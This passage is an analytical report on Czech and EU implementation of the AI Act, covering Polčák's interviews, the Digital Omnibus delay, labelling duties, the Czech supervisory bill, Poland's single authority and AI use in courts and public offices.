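His approach is clearly attractive in the loan case because it would make the discriminatory refusal the main issue. But an applicant sees only her own refusal. Someone needs access to records of how the bank handles other people's data to discover that it treats a whole group unfairly. Data-processing duties can provide that access before anyone has proved harm, which is a good reason to keep them.

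In the 2014 article, Polčák also argued that a state can enforce its rules online only through service providers, unless it cuts cables or destroys servers. Police can stop a car but have no comparable way to stop someone inside an online game. Polčák compared service providers to Greek gods, each ruling a domain, and observed that a state with power over Poseidon would in practice control the seas, including other countries' waters.

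That is a strong general argument for regulating online platforms, but it predates the Digital Services Act by eight years. Polčák is not known to have commented directly on that act. His publications on the liability of internet providers concern its predecessor, the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. They include a 2017 chapter giving a Czech perspective on "safe harbours", or exemptions from liability.

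## Timing, enforcement and Czech implementation

In the e15 interview of 3 July 2026, Polčák said that technology companies take the AI Act seriously because it is European rather than Czech law. According to a leaflet by ČTÚ, the Czech telecommunication office, a company that meets the Act's single set of requirements can sell to 450 million people across the EU, roughly forty times the population of Czechia.

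According to the newspaper's summary, Polčák also thinks the Act took effect too early, and that the EU was already amending it before it applied. He expects large technology companies to adapt to the European rules, though with plenty of exceptions. He also says Czechia was the first EU country with cybersecurity legislation, and that others used it as a model.

The point about exceptions could refer either to exemptions in the law, which do exist, or to companies that will not comply. Nobody can yet measure non-compliance in Czechia because no Czech office has the power to check.

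The cybersecurity claim is at least partly right. The Czech parliament passed a general cybersecurity act in 2014, two years before the EU adopted the NIS Directive. It is harder to establish whether other countries copied it, and Polčák is not impartial because he has advised Czech authorities in this field. Czechia has been much slower with the AI Act.

In a second interview, *Závislost na technologiích z USA a Číny ohrožuje nejen evropskou ekonomiku* (Beránek, 2026), Polčák compares regulation to raising a child. Some parents let a child try everything, and it may burn itself and learn, while others wrap it in bubble wrap. Polčák thinks Europe has so far leaned towards bubble wrap, but the comparison does not show which approach is better.

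He also told Beránek that Europe leads the world in the quantity, quality and diversity of its data, so he shares the textbook's view on this point.

### Did the Act take effect too early?

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The Digital Omnibus moved the last two stages.

| Date | What begins | Original date, if different |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans, and the duty to support AI literacy | |
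| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for states to name their authorities | |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including labelling | |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for older generative systems; the nudification ban | |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 |

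When e15 published the interview, most of the bans had applied for seventeen months and the duties for general-purpose models for eleven. The summary is therefore too broad in suggesting that the EU was amending a law that had not yet applied. That description is accurate for the high-risk duties, where the complaint about timing also has the most support.

Czechia was partly responsible for the delay. Before the Act entered into force, it proposed postponing some duties by two years, but other states refused, according to i-star.cz. Sedlák's *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence* reports that Jan Kavalírek, then the government's AI envoy, put a new proposal to the Council on 6 June 2025 and gradually won over other countries. The Commission proposed the Omnibus that November, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk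 duties would have begun.

The best argument for delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. The Act requires recruitment software, for example, to be appropriately accurate, but does not specify which tests to run or how many errors are acceptable. European standards bodies are supposed to set these details, and authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the Act. According to epravo.cz (2026), the Commission acted mainly because standards and guidance were not ready as quickly as the EU had assumed. Without them, providers would have had to guess what compliance meant and risk a large fine if they were wrong.

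Kavalírek defended the delay on the same grounds, saying it spares companies penalties for requirements that nobody is ready to meet. He has an interest in the matter, since he now promotes AI policy across the region and works for a telecommunications company. But the Commission gave a similar reason, and governments were also behind schedule. Only nine of the 27 member states had officially named their authorities by early 2026, according to interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026).

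The best argument against delay is that the people whom the duties protect must wait longer for that protection. Job applicants must wait sixteen more months for the high-risk rules to apply to employers and software companies. Some may wait much longer, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Each month of delay therefore lets more software onto the market under the old rules.

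The lack of standards also does not justify postponing every duty. An employer can appoint a trained person to oversee the software, or tell applicants about it, without a European standard. The EU could have started those duties on time and suspended fines for the technical duties.

Some evidence suggests that the delay has reduced the pressure to prepare. Nulíček (2026), in *Platnost AI Actu má posunutý budíček a mnohé firmy spí*, writes that many companies were relieved when the Omnibus took effect, and the headline describes many of them as asleep. The article is a warning to businesses and does not measure their preparation, but if it is right, companies may make the same complaint about the new dates.

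The standards bodies may, too. The Commission originally wanted the start date to depend on whether the standards were available, with the current dates as the latest possible start. According to interface, a draft report in the European Parliament called for fixed dates instead, and the final law has them. Companies now know when they must be ready, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

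Polčák's reported view is convincing for the technical duties of high-risk providers but much less convincing for the bans, which companies can obey without any standard. Even for high-risk systems, the original date was too early mainly because standards bodies and governments had not finished their work in time.

### Labelling since August 2026

The Omnibus left the main date for transparency unchanged. e15 introduces the interview by describing a duty to label AI-generated content explicitly from August, but the rule is narrower and depends on who is responsible for the system. Dohnal (2026), in *Legal News for Businesses in the Czech Republic*, sets out the duties:

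- Providers must design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI.
- Providers of generative systems must mark the output in a form that machines can read.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest.
- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people affected.

If a Brno newspaper uses AI to write an article about a council election, the article needs no label as long as a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. If the newspaper also posts a realistic fake video of the mayor, it must label the video even if an editor has approved it.

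The only transitional period, for marking the output of older generative systems, ended on 2 December. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones.

The missing Czech law greatly reduces the immediate risk of ignoring these duties, because no Czech authority can yet impose the fines.

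### What the Czech bill settles

Domácí Politika and Brejlová, in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák*, describe an adaptation bill that divides the work under the AI Act among five bodies:

- ČTÚ would be the main supervisor, with power to impose fines, and the contact point for the EU.
- The Czech National Bank would supervise AI in banks, insurers and other firms it already oversees.
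- The Office for Personal Data Protection would supervise certain other areas.
- The standards office, ÚNMZ, would vet the bodies that certify AI systems.
- The Czech Agency for Standardization would run a "sandbox", where companies can test new products under supervision before selling them.

The division of work is in dispute. According to Domácí Politika, the data protection office questions its role and argues that it will not receive enough money for its new tasks. The cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, wants to give opinions only on matters covered by its own legislation. The industry ministry, which wrote the bill, took both disagreements to the cabinet unresolved.

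The government has promised light-touch regulation. In the presentation *AI jako priorita vlády*, the current AI envoy, Kacena (2026), calls for an "unbureaucratic" national framework. ČTÚ describes its staff as guides rather than bailiffs and rules out extra Czech duties. The bill fits that promise in one important way. According to the industry ministry's account, Průmysl a obchod ČR (2026), an authority will be able to ask a company to correct a breach first, and will not open penalty proceedings if the company does so.

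Letting a company correct a violation without penalty is reasonable when the company is small and has misunderstood a new and vague rule. But a company that knows it may get this chance has less reason to comply before anyone complains. The effect on compliance will depend largely on whether ČTÚ offers the same chance to companies that break the rules knowingly or repeatedly.

The law would add few duties for companies, but the ministry estimates that enforcing it will cost more than 207 million crowns (roughly €8 million) from 2026 to 2028. ČTÚ alone needs at least 24 full-time posts. According to Sedlák's *ČTÚ rozjíždí dohled nad umělou inteligencí, nové oddělení zahájilo provoz*, its new AI department opened on 1 September with a head and three specialists. They can prepare procedures but cannot use supervisory powers until parliament passes the law.

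ÚNMZ's part of the bill concerns certification, the topic of Polčák's 2023 lecture, of which only the title survives. Under the Act, private or public bodies can assess whether certain high-risk systems meet the requirements. ÚNMZ's *Implementace AI Act v ČR* explains that the office will decide which bodies are competent to do this and supervise them, but will not certify systems or sell advice itself. This keeps the office from competing with the bodies it oversees.

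Providers of most systems on the high-risk list, including recruitment software, assess their own compliance without outside certification. The main exception is biometrics, where a provider may need an outside assessment, especially if it has not applied the relevant standards. Delays to those standards could therefore increase demand for certifiers while Czechia has no authority empowered to approve them, though a Czech provider could use an approved body in another EU country.

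### Where the bill stands

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. In May of that year the Czech government approved a plan for implementing the Act, and consultation on the bill ended in October. The Legislative Council did not discuss the bill until August 2026. By then a new government had inherited it, and the ministry had to incorporate the Omnibus. Later that month an official coordinating AI supervision at ČTÚ said in Český rozhlas Plus' *EU znovu upravila regulaci AI. Jak se bude vymáhat?* (2026) that the office was still waiting for the law and might have to wait a while longer.

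The cabinet approved the bill on 9 November 2026, but it still needs parliament's approval and the president's signature. Poslanecká sněmovna's *Návrh pořadu 38. schůze* (2026), the proposed agenda for an extraordinary session of the lower house from 3 December, lists sixteen bills but not this one. On 1 December, Průmysl a obchod ČR (2026) described the sandbox as still in preparation.

The ministry warns that the Commission could take action against Czechia for missing the deadline, and wants the AI law to take effect on the fifteenth day after publication. But according to Domácí Politika's *142 poslanců poslalo zákon o digitální ekonomice do Senátu* (2026), the lower house approved an earlier Czech law, on EU platform rules, more than two and a half years late, even though only one deputy voted against it. A similar delay would push the AI law into 2028, after the first high-risk duties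 have begun.

### Poland's single authority

Poland chose to have one new authority, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, supervise the whole market instead of dividing the work among existing authorities. According to interface, 17 of the 19 member states with a known plan had chosen to divide supervision, some among as many as 14 bodies. Only Lithuania also chose a single authority, its existing communications regulator.

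Poland's digital ministry argued that AI specialists are scarce and that several offices would compete for the same few people. The Czech data protection office's complaint about money suggests that this is a real problem. The opposing argument is that a central authority may know a lot about AI but too little about banking or medicine. The Czech plan addresses this in finance by using the central bank, but it leaves ČTÚ, the telecommunication office, responsible for many fields in which it has no particular experience.

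Poland also reduced the independence of its planned authority. The ministry first proposed a separate agency with 100 staff, costing about €105 million over ten years. After the finance ministry objected, the February 2026 draft placed the support staff inside the digital ministry and cut the estimate to about €65 million. The revised estimate is higher per year than the Czech plan's, but lower per inhabitant.

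Poland has at least passed its law, most of which took effect on 11 August 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026). But in September the lower house was still deciding who could nominate the chair of the new AI commission, which could start work in November at the earliest, according to Łozińska's *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?* (2026).

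The phrase "institutional-normative challenge" in the title of Polčák's 2025 lecture fits these problems well, but it does not show whether he would prefer the Polish or the Czech model.

### AI in courts and public offices

The chapter on case law, part of Polčák's 2024 writings on AI in courts and public offices, considers generative systems, which produce text, and predictive systems, which estimate an outcome from earlier cases. Like Tay, a system trained on past judgments would depend on its data, so it could repeat a court's habits, fair or unfair.

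The AI Act puts many such tools in the high-risk category, which includes systems intended to help a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. A program that finds similar judgments and suggests a typical sentence would normally qualify if a judge used it, but not under this heading if a defence lawyer used it to prepare an argument. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments before publication, are also outside the category.

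From 2 December 2027, a court that uses a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep the logs it generates automatically for at least six months. Before first using the system, the court will also have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but must not make the final decision for them.

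A court that officially adopts a general chatbot for legal research may be giving it a high-risk purpose that its maker never intended. The court could then take on the duties of a provider, like the employer who uses a bookshop's program to rank job applicants. Few courts have the technical staff to meet those duties.

For public offices, the Act lists particular uses of AI as high-risk rather than administrative decisions in general. These include assessing whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits and various uses in policing, migration and education. Building permits are not listed, so an office could use AI to help draft a refusal without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a judge reviewing that refusal would need to meet them to use a similar tool. The office must still give reasons under Czech administrative law, and the GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement.

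The dispute over the Czech data protection office is especially important for the courts. The Act requires states to have a data protection authority, or a comparably independent body, supervise high-risk AI in the justice system. That supervisor must not interfere with judges' decisions. If the Czech office lacks money or staff, courts could have detailed duties but little outside scrutiny of how they meet them.

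Fines are unlikely to make up for weak supervision. The Czech bill caps them at 10 million crowns (roughly €400,000) for public bodies, and a fine on a state office largely moves public money from one budget to another. An order to correct a faulty system or stop using it would better help the people whose cases the system affects.
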